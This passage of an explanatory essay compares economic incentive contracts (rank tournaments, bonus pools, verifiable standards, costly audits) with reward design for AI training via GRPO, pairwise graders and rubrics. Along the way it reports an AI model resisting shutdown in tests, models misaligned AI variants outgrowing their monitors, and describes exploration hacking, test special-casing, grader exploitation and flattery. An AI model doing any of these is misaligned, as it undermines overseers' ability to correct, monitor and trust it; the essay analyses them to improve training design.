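It is also unclear which entity would hold the stake. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes two copies of the same Claude model, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, and asks whether they are partners or rivals. The paper proposes a type of corporation in which AIs with imperfectly aligned goals could work in return for the use of a small share of its resources. The corporation would supply the reward and be the legal entity through which the work is done. This arrangement still requires an AI whose choices depend on what it will receive later, and the models tested in the prompt experiment showed no sign of that.

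*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models what happens when people copy, modify and retire AIs over time. Aligned variants give up a share of their resources for humans, and misaligned variants keep all of theirs. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a share σ of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if σq is smaller than the share that aligned ones give up. If the monitors come from the same population, detection becomes less likely as misaligned variants spread. For example, if honest monitors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a misaligned variant, detected variants lose 40 per cent of their resources and aligned variants give up 10 per cent, then misaligned variants die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more. A promise that keeps one AI cooperative would therefore not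 be enough if less cooperative variants could outgrow it.

If an agent did respond to its future prospects, its operator would be tempted to renege, as a firm is with discretionary bonuses. The operator could keep the held-back credits by declaring that the agent had failed its final review, and an agent that anticipated this would have no reason to work for them. The reneging constraint would then apply where it had not before.

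It could also give the agent a reason to resist replacement. Su acknowledges that an agent loses more by being terminated if continued operation is made valuable to it, and that a capable agent might learn to protect its position. OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in the tests described earlier even though no one had promised it continued operation. Su's safeguards include low initial permissions, several independent checks and the operator's freedom to reset the agent without negotiating. But an agent has less reason to value the promise of future credits if the operator can easily reset it.

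## Ranking performances against each other

A firm that promises a writer 500 for a clear manual can keep the money by calling the manual muddled. A firm with two writers can remove this temptation by fixing the total payment in advance and judging only who gets the larger share. Malcomson argues in *Work Incentives, Hierarchy, and Internal Labor Markets* (1984, reprinted 1986) that paying employees by rank can motivate them even when no court could enforce pay for individual performance.

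### A fixed fund

Suppose the firm signs a contract to pay two writers 100 between them, with 70 going to the one whose manual it judges clearer and 30 to the other. The argument has three steps:

1. A court cannot judge clarity, but it can read the payment records and establish that the firm paid one writer 70 and the other 30.
2. The firm pays 100 whichever writer it names. If it had promised each writer 70 for a clear manual and 30 for a muddled one, two clear manuals would cost it 140, and it could save 80 by calling both muddled.
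3. Because a false verdict saves nothing, the writers can expect the firm to name the manual it finds clearer, so each has a reason to write clearly.

Suppose a careful writer produces a clear manual 80 per cent of the time and a careless one 30 per cent of the time. The firm tosses a coin when the manuals are equally good, so two careful writers each win half the time. If one becomes careless, she wins outright 6 per cent of the time and ties 38 per cent of the time, so her chance of the larger share falls from 50 to 25 per cent. The winner gets 40 more than the loser, so care is worth 0.25 × 40 = 10 to her. If 10 is too little to make her take care, the firm has to widen the gap, for example to shares of 100 and 0, which would make care worth 25.

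Promotions can work in the same way. A firm that has to fill one senior post at a set salary saves no money by declaring that none of its junior staff deserves it. Malcomson notes that pay by rank fits both promotion from within and wages attached to jobs rather than people. MacLeod and Malcomson (2023), in *Implicit Contracts, Incentive Compatibility, and Involuntary Unemployment*, describe the original paper as a response to incomplete contracts, since a contract that pays by the hour rarely specifies everything the employee must do.

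The fund's total is fixed, so the firm neither gains nor loses money by misreporting who did better. Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, consider rankings "presumably harder to manipulate" than individual ratings. The fixed total does stop the firm from underrating everyone, but a manager who likes one of the writers can still give her the 70 at no extra cost to the firm.

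In MacLeod's contract for a single worker, the firm stays honest only by destroying money after the worst review. In the earlier example, a writer lost 600 if the firm rated her manual dreadful. Fleckinger and colleagues report a 2006 result by Rajan and Reichelstein that, with a second worker, the firm can pay that money to a successful colleague instead. If two careful writers each have a 10 per cent chance of losing 600 to the other, each loses 60 and gains 60 on average, and the firm pays the same total whatever the reviews. The firm could still conspire with one writer to condemn the other's work and share the 600.

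### Tournaments for other reasons

Economists had already recommended paying by rank for reasons unrelated to a dishonest employer. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) models two workers who each produce output equal to their skill plus luck. The worker with the higher output wins the larger of two fixed prizes. Each extra unit of skill raises a worker's chance of winning by g, so it raises her expected pay by g times the gap between the prizes. If a unit of output is worth V to the firm, a gap of V/g raises her expected pay by V for each extra unit of skill, as a piece rate would. The more luck matters, the smaller g becomes and the larger the gap has to be. If luck is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gap has to be about 3.5σV.

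Workers who don't mind risk therefore do equally well under either scheme, and the choice depends on the cost of measurement. Lazear and Rosen point out that ranking workers takes less information than measuring how much each produced. They observe that salespeople, whose sales are easy to count, typically earn piece rates, while executives compete for the top job. *Economic Contests* adds that ranking is particularly cheap when there are only one or two top prizes.

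Ranking also removes the effect of luck that the workers share. A badly designed machine makes both manuals harder to write, but doesn't change which one is clearer. Nalebuff and Stiglitz show in *Prizes and incentives* that relative pay adjusts automatically to such shared changes, and that it works better than individual pay when uncertainty about the environment is large.

Fleckinger and colleagues work out how bad an individual measure has to be before a tournament costs less than paying each person for their own result. In their model, the firm sometimes records two failures as two successes, but it always knows which of two unequal performances is better. It cannot fine anyone for failing. With the probabilities from the fund example, a tournament is cheaper only if the firm would mistake two failures for two successes more than 83 per cent of the time. If shared luck makes the writers'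 results match 10 percentage points more often, that threshold falls to 69 per cent. So in this model, poor measurement alone is a fairly weak reason to rank people.

### Bonus pools and what ranking costs

Many firms commit to a bonus pool for a whole group and let a manager use judgement to divide it. Most commonly, the size of the pool depends on a verifiable result. Baldenius and Glover (2010), in *Relational Contracts With and Between Agents*, give the example of the investment bank Bear Stearns, which in 2007 set a maximum of $165 million for five senior executives, tied the payout to return on equity, and limited each executive to 30 per cent of the pool.

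Baldenius and Glover's main concern is collusion. Repeated dealing makes a firm's promises more credible, but it also makes workers' promises to each other more credible. Suppose care costs each of the two writers 8 per manual. If both are careful, each receives 50 on average and keeps 42. If both agree to be careless, each still receives 50 and keeps all of it. A writer who breaks the agreement by working carefully wins 75 per cent of the time, which raises her average pay to 60 and leaves her with 52. She gains 2 once, then loses 8 on every later manual because the other writer stops cooperating. The agreement therefore holds at any discount rate up to 400 per cent per manual.

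How workers collude depends on how their efforts combine. Baldenius and Glover find that when each worker's effort makes the other's more productive, the pair will agree to shirk together. When one worker's effort can replace the other's, they will take turns working. Tying the pool to the team's results can make collusion harder to prevent, so a firm sometimes does better with a pool of fixed size. Baldenius and Glover also suggest rotating workers between jobs, which shortens their time together but not their time with the firm.

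A writer can also win by making her rival's manual worse, for instance by not passing on a correction from the engineers. Ritter and Taylor (2004), in *Low-Powered Incentives and the Motivation of Critical Workers*, cite earlier findings that firms should narrow pay gaps when cooperation matters, and that employees' efforts to influence their managers make this kind of pay less attractive.

Ritter and Taylor's own concern is that ranking can discourage weak workers. A larger prize motivates strong workers more than weak ones, and a weak worker who sees her chances shrinking may give up. This matters most where one poor performance spoils the whole result, as when a second violinist plays out of tune. Ritter and Taylor suggest that this is one reason why orchestras rarely tie pay to performance and why they keep all but clearly unsatisfactory players.

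With a fixed fund, the firm also pays 70 for the better manual when both are useless. Kvaløy and Olsen (2014), in *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts*, find that when the firm can observe each worker's output, the best scheme is a tournament whose winner must also reach a minimum standard. But if no court can verify whether anyone reached the standard, the firm can keep the prize money by claiming that nobody did. The workers then have to rely on the continuing relationship again.

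Ranking still makes it easier for a firm to keep its promise of a bonus. A firm that promises 500 to each of two writers may owe 1,000 at once, but if it promises 500 only to the better one, it never owes more than 500. In Fleckinger and colleagues' model, the largest bonus a firm can credibly promise a worker for succeeding when a colleague fails is twice the largest it can credibly promise each worker when both succeed.

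### Comparisons as a training signal

Trainers compare answers at two stages, the first of which is fitting a reward model to human choices. Christiano and colleagues did this for their backflipping robot using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Under this model, the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores.

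Suppose people prefer manual A to manual B 73 per cent of the time, and B to C 73 per cent of the time. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit these choices, and they predict that people will prefer A to C 88 per cent of the time. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 fit equally well, but scores of 4, 2 and 0 do not fit, because they predict that people will prefer A to B 88 per cent of the time. The model assumes that preferences are consistent, so if most people preferred C to A, no set of scores could fit all three results.

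A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so it can learn that A is the best of three manuals without learning whether a customer could follow it. People usually compare answers to the same request, so their choices also don't show whether the best manual for one machine is better than the worst manual for another.

The second comparison comes during reinforcement learning itself, when GRPO (short for group-relative policy optimisation) converts each reward in a group of answers to the same prompt into an advantage:

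advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 have an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.218. The best answer's advantage is (0.8 − 0.45)/0.218, or about 1.61. The whole group comes out as follows, along with three other groups that produce the same result:

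| Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.218 | −1.15, −0.23, −0.23, 1.61 |
| Each raised by 1 | 1.45 | 0.218 | −1.15, −0.23, −0.23, 1.61 |
| Each doubled | 0.90 | 0.436 | −1.15, −0.23, −0.23, 1.61 |
| Each divided by 10 | 0.045 | 0.0218 | −1.15, −0.23, −0.23, 1.61 |

The advantages always add up to zero, so one answer's advantage can rise only if others' fall, as with the shares of the writers who split a fixed fund. But GRPO is not a pure tournament, because the advantages depend on the gaps between rewards as well as on rank. If the best answer had received a reward of 0.5 instead of 0.8, its advantage would fall to 1.15 and the worst answer's would fall to −1.61.

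### Why trainers rank

Training thus has the same form as the fixed fund, but Malcomson's reason for the fund doesn't apply, because a trainer is not tempted to underrate answers. Lazear and Rosen's reasons apply much better.

Two raters may score the same manual 7 and 5 out of 10 but agree that it is clearer than another manual. Christiano and colleagues found that, in some domains, people could provide comparisons more easily than scores. In their simulated robot tasks, a reward model trained on comparisons also worked much better than one trained on scores. A program supplied both kinds of label in that test, so human inconsistency cannot explain the difference. The researchers attributed it to wide variation in the size of the true rewards, which made the scores hard to predict.

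A prompt's difficulty is like the badly designed machine, because it affects every answer in the group. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt earn 0.9 and 0.7, and two answers to a hard one earn 0.3 and 0.1. If training used the raw rewards, it would reinforce the worse answer to the easy prompt more strongly than the better answer to the hard one. This would even out over a very large number of samples, but it would make each adjustment noisy. Subtracting the group average gives 0.1 and −0.1 for both prompts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, uses the average instead of a second model that other methods train to predict the expected reward.

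### How the costs change in training

Sabotage mostly disappears because the model writes each answer in a group separately and no answer can affect another. It could return where a grader reads two answers side by side, since one might include false claims about the other, or where several models train in a shared environment.

Collusion is unlikely for a similar reason. If every answer in a group is careless and one happens to be better, training reinforces the better one, with no risk of later retaliation. A more capable model could still defeat the comparison by deliberately avoiding good answers in every sample, leaving the grader none to reward. Safety researchers call this exploration hacking.

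In AI training, favouritism can take the form of bias in the grader. Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that language models acting as judges can favour an answer because of its position or length. A trainer can correct for position bias by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, but this doesn't correct for length bias. If a grader adds 0.2 to the score of every long answer, the bias cancels out when all the answers in a group are long, but in a mixed group it favours the long ones, so training makes long answers more common.

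The most serious problem is that the best answer in a bad group still wins a prize. In the last row of the table, the grader gave all four answers very low scores, yet the best of them gets the same advantage as an answer that scored 0.8. A firm would waste money on such a prize, but in training it is often useful, because a model that starts badly has to improve from its own least bad attempts.

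Ranking answers against each other does harm when even the least bad answer is the wrong thing to learn. Suppose all four replies to a weak business plan flatter the user, and one flatters slightly less. Training makes that reply more likely, even though the reply the user needed was not among the four. The comparison cancels out whatever the answers have in common, which is useful when the prompt is difficult but harmful when they all share a fault. If every draft of a manual leaves out the same safety warning, the omission doesn't affect any draft's advantage.

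Programs that pass or fail an answer avoid part of this problem. If every answer fails, all the rewards are zero and GRPO makes no adjustment. But if one of four answers special-cases the tests and the other three are genuine attempts that fail, the cheating answer gets an advantage of 1.73. If it is the only one of 16 to pass, its advantage is 3.87. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it reinforces a single cheating answer most strongly on tasks that the model can hardly ever solve.

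Trainers can use a threshold more freely than firms can, because they don't save money by withholding a prize. They could set positive advantages to zero for any answer below a minimum reward, so that training discourages the worse answers without reinforcing the least bad one. But this requires reliable absolute scores, and people often choose comparisons because they lack such scores.

### Pairwise graders on open-ended work

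Some recent reinforcement learning experiments use a grader that compares two answers instead of scoring each one alone. *Writing-Zero* (2025) did this for creative writing, where no program can check the result. Its grader is a language model that generates principles for judging the writing, critiques two pieces and then scores them against each other. For each prompt, the method randomly picks one answer from the model being trained as a reference and rewards the model's other answers according to how they compare with it. The paper reports steady improvement and less reward hacking than with a grader that scores each answer alone, which tends to reward length and needless explanation. But the randomly chosen reference may be poor, and another answer can win just by being better than it.

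*Pref-GRPO* (2025) applied pairwise grading to models that generate images from text. When images are scored one at a time, GRPO turns tiny differences in score into large advantages. Scores of 0.500, 0.501, 0.501 and 0.503 produce exactly the advantages in the table, even if the differences are only noise. The paper calls these advantages illusory. Pref-GRPO instead rewards each image by the share of comparisons it wins within its group, and the paper reports more stable training with less reward hacking.

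Win rates only partly solve the problem. If a grader ranks four answers without ties, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and GRPO turns these into advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These advantages are the same whether the best answer is far better than the rest or almost identical to them. Win rates help with small differences only if the grader compares answers more accurately than it scores them, or if the trainer allows ties.

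Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation when there are many answers. Sixteen answers make 120 pairs, whereas a knockout tournament needs only 15 matches, plus any comparisons used to arrange the draw. *ArenaRL* (2026) tested such a tournament on open-ended tasks for AI agents, such as planning a trip. It reports that a seeded knockout, which keeps the strongest answers apart in the early rounds, estimated advantages almost as accurately as comparing every pair. Its grader compares the plans using written criteria rather than an overall impression.

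## Turning judgement into something a third party can apply

A firm with only one writer cannot rank her against anyone, and a firm that will hire her only once has no relationship to protect. Either firm can still try to give an outsider, such as a judge or an expert, a way to decide whether her manual is clear. Economists usually assume that courts cannot verify quality, which would make this approach look hopeless. Some legal scholars object that courts verify quality all the time, though with some expense and some errors.

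### What it costs to prove quality

Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, discuss Oliver Hart's example of his own book. Anyone can read the book and see how good it is, but Hart thought that neither he nor his publisher could prove its quality in a dispute, so his royalties depend on sales. Scott and Triantis reply that contracts often do include terms that depend on something hard to prove. In a database of 24,965 contracts, 17 per cent had a "best efforts" term and 53 per cent had a "reasonable" term.

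They think a civil court only has to decide which side's account is more likely, and that economists are wrong to imagine a judge who has to discover the truth alone. True claims are also usually cheaper to support than false ones. For example, a writer whose manual is clear can easily find ten customers who followed it. On this view, a fact is unverifiable only when proving it would cost more than the improved incentives are worth.

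In one of their examples, a seller can finish a product with a premium or an ordinary veneer:

| | Value to the buyer | Cost to the seller | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium veneer | $1,000 | $700 | $300 |
| Ordinary veneer | $600 | $500 | $100 |

The contract requires premium veneer, which costs the seller an extra $200, and sets damages of $400 for breach. By the time of a trial the buyer has used the product, so the experts disagree about its original condition. Suppose the two sides spend $100 on evidence, and the court finds the seller liable 75 per cent of the time if she used ordinary veneer. Her expected damages are then $300. She will use premium veneer if that cuts her expected damages below $100, so the court must hold an honest seller liable less than 25 per cent of the time. The parties gain $200 from the better veneer and spend $100 on the trial, so the term is worthwhile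 even though the court makes many mistakes.

Higher damages would let the parties rely on a less accurate court. With damages of $800, the seller would use premium veneer if it reduced her chance of losing by more than 25 percentage points, instead of 50. But Cohen (1998) notes in *Implied Terms and Interpretation in Contract Law* that courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreed damages that they regard as a penalty.

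*Incomplete Contracts and the Courts* points out that even when a court can partly verify what happened, its ruling often comes too late for the trade the parties should have made. For example, a ruling that step 14 was muddled does not help a customer who damaged the machine two years earlier.

### Choosing how much to make verifiable

If spending more makes an outcome easier to prove, the parties can decide how much to spend. In *Endogenous Verifiability and Relational Contracting*, Kvaløy and Olsen (2009) assume that the parties know only the probability that a court will verify the agent's output, and that the principal can raise this probability by spending more on drafting the contract.

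Suppose a court awards the writer's bonus with probability v if her manual is clear, and never if it is muddled. Writing clearly costs her 300, so the bonus has to be at least 300/v. If the firm drafts the contract carefully and raises v to 0.75, a bonus of 400 is enough. If it drafts cheaply and v is 0.5, it has to offer 600. This may help explain the surprising result in *Incentive provision when contracting is costly* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2012) that higher contracting costs can lead to stronger incentives. Replacing careful drafting with a larger bonus has its own cost, because a larger bonus gives both sides more reason to spend money on a lawsuit.

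Verifiability also depends on what evidence the parties create and choose to show. Jesse Bull and Joel Watson modelled this in 2004, with courts that see only the documents a party has an interest in disclosing. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) models a principal who designs the evidence as well as the payments. The principal can prove a breach only with evidence that the promised action could not have produced. For example, if the writer promised to test every instruction on the machine, a log showing that nobody switched it on that month proves a breach.

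Corrao and colleagues distinguish front-end costs from back-end costs. The principal pays front-end costs, such as drafting, whatever happens later, and back-end costs, such as gathering evidence, only for what the agent actually does. They find that even a small front-end cost makes the best contract coarse, with a limited number of performance levels, while back-end costs alone never do, however large they are.

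Suppose a contract treats all manuals within a quality range of width t as equally acceptable, and the firm is considering splitting that range in two. If the range is narrow, the number of writers it covers is roughly proportional to t, and each writer's deviation from the ideal quality causes a loss roughly proportional to t². The gain from splitting the range is therefore roughly proportional to t³. The drafting cost is proportional to t² because the contract has to distinguish every quality in the upper half from every quality in the lower half. If the gain is 20t³ and the cost is t², splitting is worth it only when t is above 1/20. Halving the drafting cost lowers that limit to 1/40, but with any drafting cost, some ranges are too narrow to be worth splitting.

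Back-end costs have a different effect because the principal pays to prove only what happens, which the contract influences. Precision therefore costs more only where the parties use it. Corrao and colleagues also find that their upper limit on the number of levels does not depend on how much money is at stake, which could explain why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases such as "good faith".

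### Precise rules and vague standards

Lawyers call a precise term a rule and a vague one a standard. A contract for a part that weighs ten pounds contains a rule, while one for a part "of merchantable quality" contains a standard. As Scott and Triantis describe it, someone has to choose proxies for good performance in either case. The parties can choose them at signing by writing a rule, or write a standard and leave the choice to a court. Leaving it to a court saves drafting costs but makes a trial more expensive.

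The American case Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing illustrates the use of a standard. Falstaff bought most of the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine, and agreed to pay for six years a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel sold. The royalty made each sale less profitable, which gave Falstaff a reason to sell less. The contract therefore required Falstaff to use its "best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". When the seller sued, the judge had to decide what best efforts would have achieved. He compared Falstaff's sales with those of Rheingold and Schaefer, two brewers of roughly similar size and location that distributed their own beer and so paid no such royalty. Franchise contracts often include a similar comparison from the start by requiring each outlet to match the sales of similar outlets.

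A rule can fail when circumstances change. Eastern Air Lines agreed to buy jet fuel from Gulf Oil at a price tied to the published price of one type of crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation kept the published price from tracking the market, but the court refused to replace it. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have named the published price "or any other appropriate index", which combines a rule with a standard to use if the rule fails.

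They conclude that a rule works better when the parties know things a court will never learn, and that a standard works better when the best proxy depends on events nobody can foresee. A standard guides behaviour only if the agent can predict what the court will choose. If the writer has to finish her manual before anyone knows who will buy the machine, a judge's later decision about which customers matter cannot improve her work.

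Parties can also use rules opportunistically. Cohen imagines a buyer who rejects a late delivery because the market price has fallen and he can buy the goods for less elsewhere. The delivery date was meant to protect him from delay, but he uses it to escape a bad bargain. A court can prevent this by reading a duty of good faith into the contract, though it may then misread what the parties intended.

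Some contracts make payment depend on whether the customer is satisfied. Read literally, such a contract would let a customer avoid paying by claiming to be dissatisfied. When the work is a matter of taste, such as a portrait, American courts generally let the customer refuse to pay if the dissatisfaction is honest. For functional work, they usually ask whether a reasonable customer would be satisfied.

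In Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction (1983), a subcontractor put up aluminium walls for an extension to a General Motors factory. The contract let General Motors decide whether the work was acceptable, and its representative rejected the walls because their finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from a sharp angle. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict for the subcontractor. The court thought the parties had probably not meant payment for factory walls to depend on the owner's taste, so it applied the test of whether a reasonable owner would have been satisfied.

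A court would probably treat the machine manual as functional too. The firm could then promise the writer 500 if it is satisfied, and she would have some protection if it falsely claimed to be dissatisfied. But her bonus would depend on what a judge thinks a reasonable firm would accept, which may differ from what this firm needs.

### From a standard to a rubric

Trainers face the same choice between rules and standards. "Use fewer than 2,000 words" is a rule that a program can check, while "be clear to a first-time customer" is a standard that requires a judge. A rubric breaks a broad standard into narrower ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational testing and defines a rubric as a set of explicit, organised criteria that one evaluator can apply separately and another can reproduce. The most detailed rubrics consist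 of yes-or-no questions.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use such lists as the reward in reinforcement learning. Each prompt has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A language model acting as judge reads an answer and decides whether it meets each one. If criterion j has weight w_j, and c_j is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_kc_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k).

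Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable across prompts with long and short rubrics. RLVR is the special case in which a program checks a single criterion of weight 1.

Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They also include pitfalls, with a weight of 0.9, which they phrase so that an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. A rubric for the machine manual might score two drafts like this:

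| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names every button correctly (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about the blade before the step that exposes it (essential) | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Puts one action in each step (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Includes a troubleshooting list (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids telling customers to open the machine while it is plugged in (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
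| Reward | | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 | 2.9/3.9 = 0.74 |

Following draft A could injure someone, but it gets the same reward as draft B because the points for its tidy steps and troubleshooting list offset those lost for the missing warning. Instead of using fixed weights, a trainer can show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked best overall, although fixed weights make it easier to see why an answer scored badly.

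Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of scientific ones, each with its own rubric. An expert who took 20 minutes over each medical rubric would need more than 6,600 hours, so the team had language models write the rubrics from reference answers. A short list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", takes far less work to write, but using it for every prompt produced a worse model because the list missed what each question required. In Corrao and colleagues' terms, writing criteria is a front-end cost and applying them is a back-end cost. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, speculates that language models could make contracts more complete by cutting drafting costs, as they have already done for rubrics.

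In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with 16 answers to each prompt. Compared with training on a judge's direct 1-to-10 rating, the best rubric method raised scores by up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that doctors wrote rubrics for, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A smaller experiment compared sources of rubrics, using 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing:

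| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating of the answer alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the improvement came from the reference answer. A judge given the reference answer but no rubric did almost as well as a judge given a rubric that a model had written without the reference answer. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and scored the HealthBench answers. Some of the 31 per cent gain may therefore reflect answers fitted to that model's scoring rather than better medical advice. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions have known answers.

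### Capturing an expert's judgement

If no reference answers exist, the trainer has to draw the criteria out of people who know good work when they see it. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did this for a model that rewrites questions so that a search system finds better documents. They worked in four steps:

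1. Experts graded about 100 rewritten questions on whether the documents they retrieved answered the original question, and explained each grade.
2. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the names and dates in the question.
3. They checked that a language model applying these criteria ranked good rewrites above bad ones, as the experts had.
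4. They trained the model on a weighted average of the rubric score and an automatic measure of how well the search worked.

The third step resembles a trial run of a contract term before anyone signs it. The test was fairly lenient, because the experts' grades came from the same examples that had produced the criteria.

Bansal and colleagues wanted finer scores as well as expert ones. If a model succeeds 10 per cent of the time and GRPO compares eight answers, all eight fail in 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, of groups. The model learns nothing from those groups under a pass-or-fail reward. In the researchers' experiment, the combined reward distinguished between answers in 44 per cent of groups, against 6.5 per cent for a pass-or-fail reward. It improved two measures of search quality by up to 6 and 6.7 per cent respectively.

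This is weak evidence that 100 expert judgements can substitute for a checkable outcome. Bansal and colleagues, who work for the investment company Vanguard, had financial documents in mind but tested the method on general questions with known answers. The automatic search score used those answers and was more detailed than pass or fail, so it may explain part of the gain.

### When the grader becomes the target

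A rubric makes a judgement easier to express and apply, but it has to stay accurate while a model trains against it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that training gives the model an incentive to exploit any systematic mistake the judge makes.

One method for grading models that answer questions about images reduces mistakes by using programs wherever possible. Many criteria concern a definite fact, such as the time on a clock. For these, a language model only extracts the time from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct time. The language model does not see the correct time, because it might copy that instead of the one in the answer. For criteria that need interpretation, a language model judges the answer without seeing the image, since it might otherwise work out the solution itself and give credit for something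 missing from the answer.

Yu and colleagues also prevent good performance on minor criteria from offsetting a serious failure. An answer gets 0 if it scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them, so draft A of the manual would get 0 for its missing warning.

The rule can still reward an answer that fails an essential criterion, because the method first stretches the scores within each group to make small differences count. Suppose three answers all fail an essential criterion, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Stretching changes these to 0, 0.17 and 0.5, so the best of the three now counts as a partial success and can earn a reward.

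Averaged over 15 benchmarks, the method scored between 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points higher than ordinary RLVR with three sets of training data. Yu and colleagues picked the best saved version of each model by its results on those same benchmarks, which may have inflated the scores of both methods. In their audits, using programs and hiding the correct answers reduced the number of failed answers that wrongly received credit.

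Yu and colleagues' trained grader was right about 95 per cent of criteria in a test. That would be a remarkable record for a court, but a court does not face the same pressure. The judge in the Falstaff case chose his comparison once, after Falstaff had sold its beer. The grader scored at least 128,000 answers during a training run. If one answer in 10,000 happens to contain a phrase that fools the grader, the phrase will turn up about a dozen times. Training will reinforce it each time, so chance alone can lead the model to the grader's weak points.

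The learned graders that overstated improvement in Wang, Du and colleagues' experiments gave a single overall score. A rubric leaves less room for such errors, because an answer that lacks a required warning about a blade does not meet that criterion by being long or flattering. But a language model grading with the rubric may still give credit for a sentence that says "all necessary warnings appear above" when they do not. With more criteria, the model being trained also has more chances to find such a grading error.

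Vague contract terms offer some protection against gaming. Falstaff could not aim for a sales target and neglect everything else, because it did not know which brewers the judge would choose for comparison. The legal blogger profhoffman suggests in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* that AI may make contracts vaguer for a similar reason, since explicit rules are the easiest for a language model to attack.

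This protection wears off quickly in training. Scott and Triantis note that once courts have interpreted a phrase such as "best efforts", their rulings narrow what it can mean in later contracts. Rewards have a similar effect on a model. The model is never shown the rubric, but after thousands of scores its answers fit whatever the judge accepts. A trainer can change the criteria or the judge during training, and can test the finished model with a judge that was not used to train it.

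### Changing the form of the work

Sometimes it is easier to change what the agent delivers than to improve the judge. A mathematician can often see that a proof in ordinary English is sound, but a program cannot reliably confirm it. Proof assistants such as Lean require the author to write the statement and every step of the proof in a formal language. This is more work for the author, but a small program can then check, without any judgement, that each step follows from the rules.

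However, as Gupta and Joshi warned, the formal statement may not mean what people intended. Suppose a trainer wants a proof that one quantity, f, is never smaller than another, g, and asks the model to prove that f − g is at least 0. Lean defines subtraction on natural numbers so that 3 − 5 is 0. If f and g are natural numbers, the statement is therefore true whatever their values, and the model can earn the full reward with a one-line proof that doesn't show that f is never smaller than g.

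This fault is much easier to control than a judge's errors. The trainer can have an expert read one short statement before training begins, and the model cannot alter that statement through the proofs it writes. The advantage disappears if the model also translates the problem into formal language, because it can then earn a reward by choosing a statement that is easy to prove.

The firm could similarly ask for its manual in a structured form, with each step giving one button to press and what the display should then show. Software that simulates the machine could follow the steps and report where they fail. That would make the manual's accuracy verifiable, though customers might still find it confusing.

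### Inspecting only some of the work

When a reliable check is expensive, someone has to decide when to use it. The economist Robert Townsend studied this problem for loans in 1979, and his theory is now known as costly state verification. Suppose a lender gives an entrepreneur 100 for a project. Only the entrepreneur sees how much cash it produces, unless the lender pays 10 for an audit. The project is equally likely to produce 50, 120, 180 or 240, and the lender needs to receive 100 on average.

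If the entrepreneur owed a share of the cash, she would always gain by reporting less, so the lender would have to audit every time. Townsend found that, under certain assumptions, the best contract is ordinary debt. Here the entrepreneur owes 120, and the lender audits only if she fails to pay, then takes all the cash. The lender receives 50 − 10 = 40 a quarter of the time and 120 otherwise, an average of 100. When the project produces 120 or more, she gains nothing by lying, because she would be audited and lose everything. The expected cost of auditing falls from 10 to 2.5.

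The result does not generally hold with several lenders or several risky projects, but the principle is useful elsewhere. The firm and the writer could agree that the firm pays the bonus unless it complains. If it complains, an expert reads the manual, and whichever side turns out to be wrong pays the expert's fee. If the expert is accurate, the firm has no reason to complain about a clear manual, and the expert rarely has to read one.

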